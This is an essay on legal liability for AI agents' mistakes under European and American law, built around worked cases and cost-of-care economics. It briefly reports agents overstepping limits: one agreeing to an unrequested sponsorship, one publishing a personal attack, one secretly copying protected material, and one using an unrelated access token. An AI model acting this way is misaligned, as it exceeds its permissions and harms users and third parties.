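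European law doesn't separate manufacturing and design defects in this way. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that when a group of pacemakers or implanted defibrillators has an abnormally high risk of failure, a court can treat every device in the group as defective without proof that the particular one had failed. But a patient with an implanted heart device can expect far more safety than someone using an agent to tidy a laptop, so the case doesn't mean that every agent with a small error rate is defective.

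In both systems, the stronger claim is that the deployer failed to limit the harm a misunderstanding could cause. A deployer that knows its agent will sometimes misunderstand people can put a limit on the heating or keep deleted photographs for a while. If it lets a single guess cause permanent damage, the claimant can criticise that decision without showing that the model should have understood the instruction. The deployer's best remaining argument is that the safeguard would have made the product much less useful, which is sometimes true for file deletion but rarely for heating in winter.

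### The three cases under both systems

In the wrong-Portland case, the user recovers nothing under either system, even if the AI agent was badly designed, because the $620 ticket is a pure economic loss. The European directive excludes such losses, and the American economic loss rule normally bars them. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell AI agents under their own brand must likewise pay for harm to people but not for lost money. The Commission withdrew a planned EU directive on AI liability, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left. The user must rely instead on contract law, payment law or consumer protection.

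In Europe, the bookkeeper has a reasonable claim for the deleted photographs. The directive covers the destruction or corruption of data, including the cost of recovering it, as long as the data isn't used for professional purposes. If the bookkeeper could restore the photographs from a backup at no cost, there might be no loss to compensate. The main dispute would be over whether the agent was defective, and the bookkeeper's best evidence is that it gave no warning before emptying the trash.

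The invoices are excluded, and so is any file that the bookkeeper used even partly for work. This is stricter than the rule for physical property, which excludes only things used exclusively for work. If the laptop had caught fire, the bookkeeper could have claimed for it despite using it for both work and personal purposes. The client can't recover its unpaid bills either.

National courts would have to decide how much of the $3,000 recovery bill was for the photographs. If nine-tenths of the work concerned them, the answer might be $2,700. But if the firm charged a flat fee for the whole disk, the bookkeeper could argue that recovering the photographs alone would have cost $3,000. National law also determines whether a family can be compensated for the sentimental value of corrupted pictures. German law generally compensates distress only when it results from an injury to the person, so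 a family there would probably get little or nothing for that loss.

In the United States, the bookkeeper would probably lose. To win, the bookkeeper would need a court to accept that the AI agent is a product, that the files count as other property and that a safer design was available. Even then, the deployer would rely on the liability cap in its contract, which could reduce the claim to $240. The Restatement rejects contractual limits on product liability for harm to people, but it doesn't give the same protection for damage to property.

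*The cold house.* The neighbour has the best product liability claim of the three. The directive covers damage to the flat, and the neighbour's hotel bill counts as a loss resulting from that damage. An AI agent that turns off the heating in January without asking, and with no minimum temperature set, falls well short of the safety people can expect from something that runs their home. The neighbour could claim the whole $12,000 from the deployer.

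The family's vague instruction wouldn't reduce that amount. Under the directive, a company can't pay an injured person less because a third party also contributed to the damage, and in the neighbour's claim the family is a third party. The family can also claim for its own ruined floor, but its carelessness could reduce that payment. A company that owned the flat below would have no claim under the directive, because only natural persons can claim.

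An American court could reach the same result for the neighbour. The flat is clearly other property, the temperature limit is an obvious alternative design, and the neighbour never agreed to a cap. But it is uncertain whether the state's courts would treat the AI agent as a product. A lawsuit with expert witnesses could also cost more than $12,000, so the neighbour would be wise to claim on a home insurance policy and let the insurer decide whether to pursue the deployer.

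## Negligence: how blame is shared among user, deployer and developer

If a court refuses to treat the AI agent in the cold house as a product, the neighbour can still sue for negligence. The neighbour can also sue the family for negligence, but not for product liability, because the family made no product.

The neighbour must show that each defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by being less careful than a reasonable person, and so caused a kind of damage that the law compensates. The damage is easy to show because the water ruined physical property. The wedding guest's claim for $620 would usually fail on this requirement because of the economic loss rule. Duty should also be fairly easy to show. American law generally expects people to take reasonable care not to cause physical harm, and a company that controls a home's heating can foresee that a burst pipe will soak the flat below.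 The parties will mostly argue about breach and causation.

A common test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is careless to omit a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a deployer's AI agent runs the heating in 100,000 homes and causes one burst pipe per 10,000 homes each winter. Ten bursts at $12,000 each cost $120,000. If a minimum temperature setting would prevent them all and cost $30,000 to build, the deployer is careless to leave it out. Juries rarely have such neat figures, but the test shows why a deployer would struggle to justify omitting a cheap precaution.

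### Whether the family was careless

The family also seems negligent under the same test, because adding "except the heating" would have taken only three words. But failing to take a precaution counts against people only if they had reason to think of it. Courts ask what a reasonable person would have realised, so it's no excuse that this family never thought about pipes. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English landowner built a haystack near his boundary, ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire, and said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire, and the fire destroyed his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgment, but the court held him to the standard of an ordinarily prudent man.

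Adults in cold places should know that pipes freeze, so the neighbour would have a strong claim if the family had switched off the boiler by hand. But a reasonable person doesn't need to know how a language model interprets "everything". The family would expect a house-sitter to leave the heating on low, and the deployer's advertising may have encouraged them to expect the same of the AI agent. They therefore have a better excuse for not knowing how the agent would behave than they would for not knowing that pipes freeze. That excuse would be much weaker if the agent had switched off the freezer during their last holiday.

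In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) would put little blame on an inexperienced user. They propose that courts treat an AI system's goals, predictions and safeguards as evidence of what the people behind it intended, foresaw and guarded against. A court would then rate each party's contribution as heavy, moderate or light. In their example, a user asks for a report on the renewable energy market, and the AI agent secretly creates helper programs that copy protected material. The user's contribution is light and the developer's is heavy, because the design kept the user from knowing about the copying. If a user told the agent to bypass a competitor's access restrictions, that user's contribution would also be heavy.

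The family is much closer to the first user than the second. But a jury might reasonably give the family slightly more blame than the first user, because the family could have thought of the pipes, whereas only the developer could have known about the helper programs. The developer's large share of the blame also depends on evidence that Mukherjee and Chang wrote into the example, including internal test reports and a logged prediction of the infringement. A real neighbour would have to find evidence like that.

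A warning could increase the family's share of the blame if it was specific and appeared at the right time. If the screen had read, "This includes the heating. Frost is forecast and pipes may burst. Continue?" and the family had tapped "yes", they would have known the risk, and a jury could put most of the blame on them. Similarly, Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that when users put an AI agent into autonomous mode, an informed and specific choice can increase their share, but it doesn't give the agent permission for every serious act that follows.

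A defendant can sometimes argue that a claimant knowingly accepted a risk. That defence might reduce or defeat the family's claim for its own ruined floor, but it can't affect the neighbour's claim, because the neighbour didn't click to accept anything.

### What the deployer should have done

Setting the minimum temperature that would make the product's design safer is also the most obvious precaution in a negligence claim. But negligence also covers how the deployer ran the service, including how it tested the AI agent, watched for problems and responded to complaints.

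Testing should cover conditions in which a normally sensible action becomes dangerous. After a collision in October 2023, a driverless Cruise car pulled over, as its programmers intended, and dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it. Mukherjee and Chang explain that the software had misclassified the collision. Pulling over is usually safe, and so is turning off appliances in an empty home, but a deployer that tested its AI agent only in summer would have missed the risk to the pipes in winter.

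A deployer that keeps running the software after the sale can also monitor what happens. If the thermostat reports that an empty house has fallen to 3°C, the deployer could alert the family or turn the heating back on. After the first burst pipe, it could stop its agent from switching off boilers until its engineers had a permanent fix. Doing nothing after several complaints would look much worse than failing to anticipate the first accident, and might amount to gross negligence.

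The deployer can't avoid liability just by showing that its competitors took no more care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

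Yao would turn some of these precautions into a standard of care. An AI agent would have to get confirmation before any high-risk action, show how certain it is of its advice, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A court could check for these features without judging how the model reasons.

Yao applies the standard to four incidents. In the first, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao would hold the companies responsible if they had set no spending limit or confirmation step, and would give Heyneman a share of the blame if he had knowingly granted blanket authority to make payments. (A negligence claim would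 still face the economic loss rule.)

The second incident is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao would put most of the blame on the lawyers if the software had clearly told them to verify its citations, but the developer could be liable if the citations had been presented as genuine. The third is a scenario based on lawsuits against Character.AI, in which a companion chatbot gradually begins to encourage self-harm without any instruction from the user. Yao would hold the developer strictly liable. In the fourth, an AI agent reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The person running the agent had given it broad freedom and had not reviewed the post. That person's share of the blame would depend on how much freedom they had knowingly granted and whether they had ignored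 warning signs, but the companies might still bear most of it.

Yao classifies a harmful act by asking whether the user set a goal, whether a chain of steps links that goal to the act, whether the act was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. In the cold house case, the first three answers are probably yes. Yao would then compare the agent to an independent contractor, so liability for a dangerous method would fall on the developer or deployer, not automatically on the user.

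This comparison fits Heyneman's case better than the family's, because he asked for meetings and got a sponsorship deal, while the family asked for everything to be turned off and it was. The confirmation rule is also harder to apply to heating than to large payments. Turning off a boiler is an everyday action that becomes dangerous only when it is freezing outside, so the rule helps only if the deployer has thought of frost. Yao also often groups the developer and deployer together, so the standard gives a jury little help in dividing the blame between them.

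### What the developer knew and told others

The developer's share depends largely on what it knew about its model and whether it disclosed it. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, says software developers' two main duties are to make reliable software and to give adequate instructions for using it. Herbosch argues that people who choose to rely on an AI agent should bear more responsibility the more its developer tells them.

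Suppose the developer's tests showed that the model often reads "everything" literally. The deployer's share of the blame should rise if the developer warned it not to give the model unlimited control of essential equipment, while the developer's share should rise if it didn't disclose the results. A general statement that the model can make mistakes doesn't help the deployer much, because it identifies no particular danger.

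Mukherjee and Chang would also hold developers responsible for knowing about risks described in a model's training data. That data almost certainly included advice about frozen pipes, and the model would probably have warned the family if they had asked. But training data describes nearly every known danger, so this rule would make almost any accident foreseeable. It would be fairer to hold developers responsible for the risks they learned about from their own tests and from complaints.

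Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, a Stanford white paper, argue that some companies may be reckless, not just negligent. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a known, serious risk, and it can lead to punitive damages. They suggest that courts could infer this knowledge if a company deliberately avoided practical stress tests. In one of their experiments, AI agents never drifted from their goal in 50 trials, despite a series of failures. This makes persistence foreseeable, but it doesn't show that any developer knew about the risk to pipes.

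The paper also proposes five factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional: how independently it acted, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged reliance, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting was. In the cold house example, these factors support different conclusions. The agent followed the instruction closely and met no obstacles, but the deployer may have encouraged the family to rely on it, and nobody may be able to explain why it included the heating.

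The neighbour doesn't need to prove intention, and proving it wouldn't show which company should pay. Gervais and Nay say responsibility should follow what each party controls, which is sensible but doesn't give a jury a way to choose percentages. In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, the Jones Walker lawyers Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) find the factors useful for organising a case but note that they are not an established legal test.

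### Whether more care would have prevented the damage

The neighbour must also show that the damage probably wouldn't have happened if the defendant had been careful. This is easy to prove against the deployer, because a working temperature limit would have kept the pipes warm whatever the model did.

Causation is harder to prove against the developer. Suppose the existing model produces a question about the heating in 10% of cases like this one, and better training would have raised that to 45%. Out of 100 families, 90 get no question, and better training would have produced one for 35 of those 90. Even if every question prevented a burst pipe, the chance that better training would have prevented this one is only 39%. The neighbour needs to show more than 50%, so the claim against the developer fails, even though the training was careless and better training would have prevented many accidents.

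Herbosch compares causation problems like this to those in medical negligence, where it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have helped, and suggests that similar solutions could work for AI. Some states let patients collect damages for a lost chance of recovery. A similar rule would give the neighbour 39% of the $12,000, or about $4,700. But American courts have mostly confined the rule to medicine, so the neighbour would be asking a court to extend it significantly.

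### When a later act breaks the chain

A careless defendant can sometimes avoid liability if someone else's later act was a "superseding cause" of the harm. But a later act doesn't usually count if the risk of it is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Leaving out a temperature limit is careless because a user might give a vague instruction in freezing weather, so the deployer can't escape liability by pointing out that the family gave one.

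The developer has a better argument if it gave the deployer a specific warning and the deployer deliberately ignored it. A court might still divide the blame between them, because companies often ignore warnings. The chain of causation is more likely to break if someone does something both deliberate and unexpected. For example, the deployer would have a good defence if a burglar bypassed its temperature limit to flood the building.

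Surprising behaviour by the software rarely breaks the chain of causation. Safeguards are added mainly because an AI agent may misunderstand people, so a misunderstanding is usually the very risk they were meant to address. It is generally enough that a careful company would have foreseen that the agent might switch off something important and damage a home, even if nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of steps. Yao accepts that foreseeing the general danger can establish a duty of care, but points out that it doesn't show how to divide the blame.

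Some behaviour may still be impossible to foresee. Mukherjee and Chang would find no fault if reasonable testing could not have revealed the risk, the system had not flagged it, and poor safeguards had not made it possible. Suppose the family asked the agent to turn off only the lights, but it exploited an unknown flaw in the thermostat to shut down the boiler. The deployer could argue that this was unforeseeable, although the PocketOS incident, in which an agent used a token from an unrelated file, weakens that argument.

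### The defence that California removed

California's AB 316, codified in section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars defendants from arguing in their defense that an AI system autonomously caused the harm. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault.

Suppose the cold house is near Lake Tahoe in California. The rule covers people who only used the AI as well as the deployer, so neither the family nor the deployer can blame the agent's autonomy. The deployer can still argue that it tested the agent thoroughly in winter conditions, that nobody could have predicted this mistake, or that the family gave a careless instruction. The family can argue that its instruction was reasonable and that the companies were at fault.

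The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared courts would exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The state Senate amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. A company can therefore still use much of the evidence it might have used to blame the AI, but only to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

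It is unclear how much this law was needed. The law firm Baker Botts says some AI developers have attempted the banned defence. But a legislative summary, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), found no case where the defence had succeeded and gave only one example of an attempt, Air Canada's argument about its chatbot. Lee and colleagues call the law narrow and note that it doesn't create strict liability.

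### Dividing the $12,000

Juries divide fault without a formula, by considering how each party created the risk and how closely its conduct is connected to the harm. Suppose a jury puts 10% of the fault on the family, 60% on the deployer and 30% on the developer. If everyone can pay, the family owes $1,200, the deployer $7,200 and the developer $3,600.

Suppose the deployer is insolvent. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share, so the neighbour gets $4,800 and loses the other $7,200 despite having done nothing wrong. Under joint liability, the neighbour can collect the full $12,000 from any party at fault, including the developer. A party that pays more than its share can seek contribution from the others, but it will get nothing from the insolvent deployer. Some states instead divide an insolvent party's share among the others in proportion to their fault.

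| Rule, if the deployer pays nothing | Neighbour receives | Family pays in the end | Developer pays in the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Several liability | $4,800 | $1,200 | $3,600 |
| Joint liability, neighbour collects from developer | $12,000 | $1,200 | $10,800 |
| Joint liability, neighbour collects from family | $12,000 | $8,400 | $3,600 |
| Joint liability, deployer's share divided | $12,000 | $3,000 | $9,000 |

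Joint liability protects the neighbour, but it can be very hard on the family. The neighbour might well claim against the family first, because the family lives upstairs and probably has insurance. The family would then have to recover money from a distant company, and could bear 70% of the loss even though it was only 10% at fault.

State rules vary. Florida generally uses several liability. California uses joint liability for economic damages such as repair bills, and several liability for non-economic harm such as distress. In Texas, a defendant is usually jointly liable only if it bears more than 50% of the fault. Only the insolvent deployer does in this example, so the neighbour would again get only $4,800. Under English law, the neighbour can generally recover everything from any party liable for the damage, and that party can then seek contribution from the others.

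Contracts can change who pays in the end. If the family paid the neighbour and sought $7,200 from a solvent deployer, the deployer's liability cap could block most of the claim, and an indemnity could require the family to cover a company's own share of the loss.

The family's fault also affects its own claim. If its floor and plumber cost $5,000, most states would reduce its compensation by 10%, to $4,500. But a few, including Maryland and Virginia, generally bar a negligence claim if the claimant was at fault at all, so the family would get nothing. The deployer's liability cap could reduce the claim in any state.

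### Who has the logs

The percentages of fault a jury assigns will depend heavily on the records. Evidence that the AI agent read a frost forecast just before turning off the heating would count against the companies, while evidence that the family approved a prompt mentioning frozen pipes would count against the family. If the agent had always left the heating on until the developer updated the model a week before the loss, the jury would look more closely at the developer.

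The family can probably see its conversation with the agent, and the thermostat company may have the temperature readings. The deployer usually holds the most useful records, including the agent's commands, its permissions and the exact prompts it displayed. The developer may have copies of the model's inputs and outputs, but the neighbour has none of these records.

The neighbour can demand these records in a lawsuit, but a company may have routinely deleted them by then. The neighbour should therefore quickly send every company involved a written request to preserve them. Lee and colleagues advise companies to keep records of their tests, permissions and approval steps, and of how the system was set up at the time. These records can also help a careful deployer prove that it took reasonable precautions.

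Yao would treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design and might require the company that controlled them to disprove fault. Gervais and Nay would let courts draw conclusions against a defendant that controlled an AI system but can't reconstruct what it did. Both proposals go beyond the rules in American federal courts, where a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to keep them from the other side. The rule also covers only records that the party had a duty to preserve for a lawsuit, not records that it never made. A deployer that logs very little can therefore be in a stronger legal position than one whose detailed logs reveal its mistakes.

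## What each rule does to spending on safety

The rule that decides who pays for a loss also affects how many losses there are. A deployer that expects to pay for its AI agent's mistakes has much more reason to spend money preventing them than one whose users will pay. Economists therefore judge a liability rule by the total of the losses and the cost of preventing them, and the best rule has the smallest total, whoever pays it.

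### The Hand formula and the least-cost avoider

Judge Hand's negligence test from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), now called the Hand formula, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. In that case, a barge broke loose in New York Harbor shortly after workers from a tug had adjusted its ropes, then hit a tanker and sank. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours without a good excuse. If he had been on board, he could have called nearby tugs with pumps for help. Hand held that the barge company should have had someone there during working hours, so it could recover only two-thirds of the loss from the sinking. He applied the test to the party claiming compensation, and a court could do the same with a user who claims compensation for a loss caused by an AI agent.

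The formula requires a court to work out what a precaution would have cost and how much it would have saved. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish version of a Yale Law Journal article, proposed that the court answer an easier question instead, namely which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. That party, the least-cost avoider, would pay for the accident and decide for itself which precautions were worth taking.

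When an AI agent makes a mistake, the least-cost avoider, meaning the party that could have prevented the loss most cheaply, is usually the deployer or the model developer. A company can see thousands of errors where a user sees one, and it can spread the cost of a fix over all of them. Calabresi and Hirschoff give the example of a $100 safety device that prevents ten accidents of the same size, and so costs $10 per accident. But *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) points out that the least-cost avoider idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. Users and deployers can each prevent only some of an AI agent's errors.

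### The cost of 1,000 purchases

Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 purchases (all the figures here are invented). Without precautions, five are mistakes that cost $400 each, a total of $2,000. The deployer can add a confirmation step for $300, which leaves one mistake. Or users can check every purchase carefully, which takes about three minutes each. If that time is worth $1 per purchase, checking costs $1,000 and leaves three mistakes.

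The confirmation step costs $300 and prevents $1,600 of losses, so the Hand formula requires it. It cuts the total cost from $2,000 to $700. Careful checking by users costs $1,000 and prevents only $800 of losses, which raises the total to $2,200, so users aren't careless if they skip it. Adding careful checking to the confirmation step isn't worthwhile either, because users would spend $1,000 to prevent part of the remaining $400 of losses.

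The deployer should therefore act, but whether it does depends on the rule.

| Rule | Deployer pays without the step | Deployer pays with the step | Does it add the step? | Users then pay | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Users bear all losses | $0 | $300 | No | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Negligence | $2,000 | $300 | Yes | $400 | $700 |
| Strict liability | $2,000 | $700 | Yes | $0 | $700 |
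| Liability capped at $20 per error | $100 | $320 | No | $1,900 | $2,000 |

If users bear losses they can't foresee, the deployer would spend $300 on the confirmation step and gain nothing. Under negligence, a deployer that omits the step is careless and pays for all five mistakes. If it adds the step, it has taken enough care, and the user pays for the one mistake that still occurs. Under strict liability, the deployer pays for every mistake either way, so it adds the step to reduce the bill.

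The cap produces the same total as no liability. If the deployer owes only a $20 fee per error, the step reduces its payments from $100 to $20, and the deployer won't spend $300 on the step to save $80. Leaving the step out saves the deployer $220 and costs its users another $1,520. Adding the step would save the deployer money only if the cap exceeded $75 per error. Real contracts often have higher caps, but also exclusions that can leave users with nothing.

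### Negligence and strict liability compared

Negligence and strict liability lead to the same amount of care in this example, and Shavell shows that this is true in general if courts make no mistakes. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm. The best level of care, *x\**, minimizes *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability, the company pays for both its care and the harm, so its expected cost is that sum and it chooses *x\**. Under negligence, a company that spends *x\** doesn't pay for the harm. If it spends less, it must pay for the harm, which raises its expected total cost, so it also chooses *x\**.

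Strict liability and negligence lead to different spending on safety when a court can't see everything a company does. Suppose the deployer could prevent the remaining mistake by spending $150 on better testing, but outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it had. Under strict liability it would do the testing, because the mistake would cost it $400. Under negligence, adding the confirmation step already protects it from claims, so the testing would save it nothing. This is a serious weakness of negligence for AI agents, since much of the work that makes them safer happens inside companies.

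Strict liability also makes prices reflect the losses that remain when everyone is careful. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) points out that under negligence, careful taxi drivers don't pay for the pedestrians they injure, so fares are too low and people take too many taxis. Similarly, if some pipes freeze despite a sensible temperature limit, under negligence the neighbours bear the losses, and the price of the AI agent that ran the heating doesn't include them.

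Users and victims can take care too. If they receive full compensation however careless they are, they have less reason to take care, so strict liability needs a defence that reduces or removes compensation for careless claimants. With that defence, strict liability can lead both sides to take the right amount of care, and so can negligence. But Shavell proves that no rule based only on care can also make both sides engage in the risky activity the right amount, because each would have to bear the full loss, and they can't both do that. He therefore prefers strict liability when limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's. That favours strict liability in the cold-house case, because the neighbour's activity is living downstairs, which they can hardly reduce.

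Courts could also divide the remaining loss between parties who were both careful. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, find that this can work better than making one side bear it all, particularly when both sides influence the risk in similar ways. The deployer that added the step and the user who gave a sensible instruction might each pay $200 of the remaining $400. Sharing doesn't have to weaken either party's reason to be careful, as long as a party who was the only careless one still pays everything.

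American product liability is less strict than the strict liability in this model. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how American law has drifted toward a negligence standard for defective designs and warnings. A claimant who can't identify the missing test or safeguard may therefore lose, so the deployer has no more reason to spend the extra $150 than it would have under negligence.

### Whether competition would be enough

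If users knew the risk, the deployer might add the confirmation step without any law. Mistakes cost users an average of $2 per purchase without the step and 40 cents with it. A deployer could add 30 cents to its price to cover the step. Informed users would still be $1.30 better off, so competitors without the step would lose customers.

But users have to know which deployer is safer. In a 1980 article, Shavell considers restaurants whose customers know the general risk of food poisoning but can't tell which kitchens are clean. A restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals, so none of them spends enough. Users of AI agents have the same problem. Someone who makes ten purchases a month would see a mistake about once every 20 months without the confirmation step and once every eight years with it. They would probably have changed services several times before learning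 which one was safer.

A deployer could show users that its agent is safe by promising to pay for the agent's mistakes. The law firm FBT Gibbons suggests that some companies may accept a capped amount of liability for their AI agents' errors to build trust. American Express, a card company, plans to offer purchase protection of this kind. But users who underestimate the risk won't pay much for a guarantee. Someone who thinks an agent never buys the wrong thing sees no reason to choose a service that charges more for one.

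### When users stop paying attention

Full compensation might make users careless. Suppose the deployer has added the step and refunds every mistake, and its users respond by giving vaguer instructions and approving purchases without looking. If mistakes rise from one to three, the total cost rises from $700 to $1,500. That is still less than the $2,000 it would be without the step, but more than half of the saving has been lost. The effect may be smaller in practice, because users still want to avoid losses that a refund doesn't cover, such as missing a wedding.

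A strong defence against careless users creates a different problem, because it can leave precautions to the party who must spend more on them. Calabresi and Hirschoff imagine a $100 accident that the injurer could prevent for $5 and the victim for $50. If a careless victim receives nothing, the injurer may skip the $5 precaution and expect the victim to take the $50 one, which prevents the accident but wastes $45. A deployer could similarly leave out a cheap safeguard if courts expected laypeople to inspect everything their AI agents do.

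The example may also overstate how well confirmation steps work, since it assumes that one prevents four mistakes out of five. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of the unwanted ones. If users let through two of the five mistakes, the total cost is $1,100. Participants also spent about eight seconds on each decision, which adds roughly $44 per 1,000 purchases if users' time is worth $20 an hour. The step is still a good investment, because at $300 it breaks even if it stops 15% of mistakes.

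Adding more prompts is a much worse investment. Each one takes time from users, not the deployer, and makes users less likely to read the next. Shavell finds that companies tend to take too much care when they fear courts will misjudge them. A deployer worried about negligence claims might therefore ask for approval constantly, mainly to have a record that the user clicked. Strict liability gives it less reason to do so, unless a click is enough to prove the user was careless.

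The confirmation step also has to work. Haykel notes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) that the safeguard failure behind Fowler's $31 egg purchase might have allowed a much larger purchase. If a rule gives a deployer credit for having a safeguard, whether or not it works, the deployer has little reason to maintain it.

### When two companies could fix the same problem

Suppose the only available precaution is better training, which costs the model developer $1,000 and prevents four of the five mistakes. It is worth doing, because it prevents $1,600 of losses. But if the developer and deployer each pay half of every loss, the developer saves only $800 and doesn't improve the training.

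Shavell shows that negligence can solve this problem. If the deployer has been careful and the developer hasn't, the developer pays for the whole loss, so it has a reason to spend the $1,000. This works only if a court can tell what training a careful developer would have done, which is among the hardest things for an outsider to prove. The companies could also solve the problem themselves. The training saves the deployer $800 too, so the deployer could offer the developer $300 towards it. Developers and deployers can make such a deal because, unlike strangers who collide on a road, they already have contracts. But a small deployer that accepts a developer's standard terms can't negotiate about training.

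*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) studies accidents that either of two parties could prevent alone, when neither knows what prevention would cost the other. Each party's care protects both from liability, so each is tempted to rely on the other, and together they take too little care. Fines for leaving out a precaution would work better, because a party would have to pay even if no accident happened. But this result assumes an ideal regulator that knows which precautions to require, and no regulator yet has much experience with AI agents.

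Sometimes both companies act when only one needs to. If the developer and the deployer each add a $300 confirmation screen and one $400 mistake still gets through, the total cost is $1,000, compared with $700 if only one had added a screen. The user also has to approve everything twice.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that when several parties can each reduce the risk, any party that a rule leaves without liability will invest too little in safety. This is a good objection to putting the whole loss on a single least-cost avoider when each party has a different problem to fix. For example, the developer's model may misread instructions while the deployer's program lets it delete anything. But if either company could add the same confirmation screen, it's enough for one of them to be liable.

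### Companies that can't pay and users who don't claim

A court can't make a company pay more than the company has. Suppose a startup with $500,000 handles a million purchases. The confirmation step now costs $300,000 and reduces losses from $2 million to $400,000. Under strict liability, the startup loses everything either way. Without the step, it pays out its $500,000. With the step, it has only $200,000 left to meet $400,000 of claims, so it has no financial reason to add the step. Under negligence, it could add the step, owe nothing and keep $200,000.

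Shavell finds that negligence generally still gives companies enough reason to take care when they have somewhat less money than the harm they could cause, though it also fails when they have far less. One solution is to make a richer company pay if it has some control over the poorer one, as when a large contractor is liable for its subcontractors' accidents. A model developer that had to cover losses caused by its bankrupt customers would soon start asking whether its customers used confirmation steps.

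Liability is also ineffective if too few users claim. Suppose only one in 20 users who lose $400 files a claim. Under strict liability, the deployer expects to pay $100 without the step and $20 with it. The step saves it only $80, as with the cap, so it doesn't add the step. About one in five of these users would have to claim before the deployer had a reason to add it.

Courts could make up for the missing claims by awarding 20 times the loss, or $8,000 for each $400 mistake. Shavell's survey supports such a multiplier when injurers often escape liability, but ordinary compensation covers only the harm. Group lawsuits and simple refund procedures would help by getting more people to claim.

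But more claims would bring more legal costs. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) reports that the American system spends, on average, more than a dollar on legal expenses to transfer a dollar to the victim of a product accident. At that rate, compensating the user for the one remaining $400 mistake would add at least $400 in legal expenses, raising the total under strict liability from $700 to at least $1,100. Shavell's survey notes that negligence leads to fewer claims than strict liability, but each one tends to cost more because the parties have to argue about whether someone was careless.

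### Useful services that companies withhold

Too much liability can make a company withdraw a service that does more good than harm. Suppose an AI agent that runs home heating saves 10,000 families $10 each per winter, or $100,000 in total. It also causes one burst pipe each winter, which does $12,000 of damage to a neighbour's flat. If courts also held the deployer liable for nine similar bursts that old boilers had caused, it would owe $120,000. That is more than it could charge the families, so it would have to stop offering the service.

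Withdrawing a service can be the right choice, for example if the 1,000 purchases saved users $1,500 worth of time but caused $2,000 of losses, and nobody could find an affordable safeguard. A deployer that pays for the losses will discover that they exceed the benefit, but one that leaves them to its users may keep selling the service for years.

New products may also face harsher treatment than old ones. In a 2012 review for the Cato Institute, the economist Kip Viscusi warns that a product may be safer overall than what it replaces but create an unfamiliar risk, and that a bias against such risks would discourage innovation. An AI agent that made half as many booking mistakes as people do could still lead to more lawsuits, because people who book the wrong flight themselves have no one else to sue.

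### What insurers price and what they exclude

Insurance can preserve a deployer's incentive to take precautions if the insurer can see them. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, full cover for the 1,000 purchases would cost $2,000 without the confirmation step and $400 with it. The deployer would spend $300 on the step to save $1,600 in premiums. If the insurer can't tell whether the step exists, it must charge the same premium either way, and the incentive disappears. Insurers can restore some of the incentive by making the deployer bear part of each loss.

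Insurance is also least attractive to companies with few assets, whose victims need it most. Shavell gives the example of someone with $10,000 who buys cover for a $100,000 liability. Most of the premium pays for $90,000 of losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard generative-AI exclusions to businesses' general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the three written by the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms for the industry. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes bodily injury and property damage under a policy's coverage for products and completed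 work.

The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A language model that writes commands for a thermostat seems to fit this definition. One form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes injury "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that American courts often read broadly.

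If the deployer in the cold-house case has a policy with the broadest exclusion, its insurer could refuse to cover the neighbour's $12,000 claim. A large company would pay anyway, but a small one might not be able to. The exclusion would make little difference to the Oregon ticket, because general liability policies don't normally cover purely financial losses. Insurance for professional errors sometimes does, but the insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for some of those policies too.

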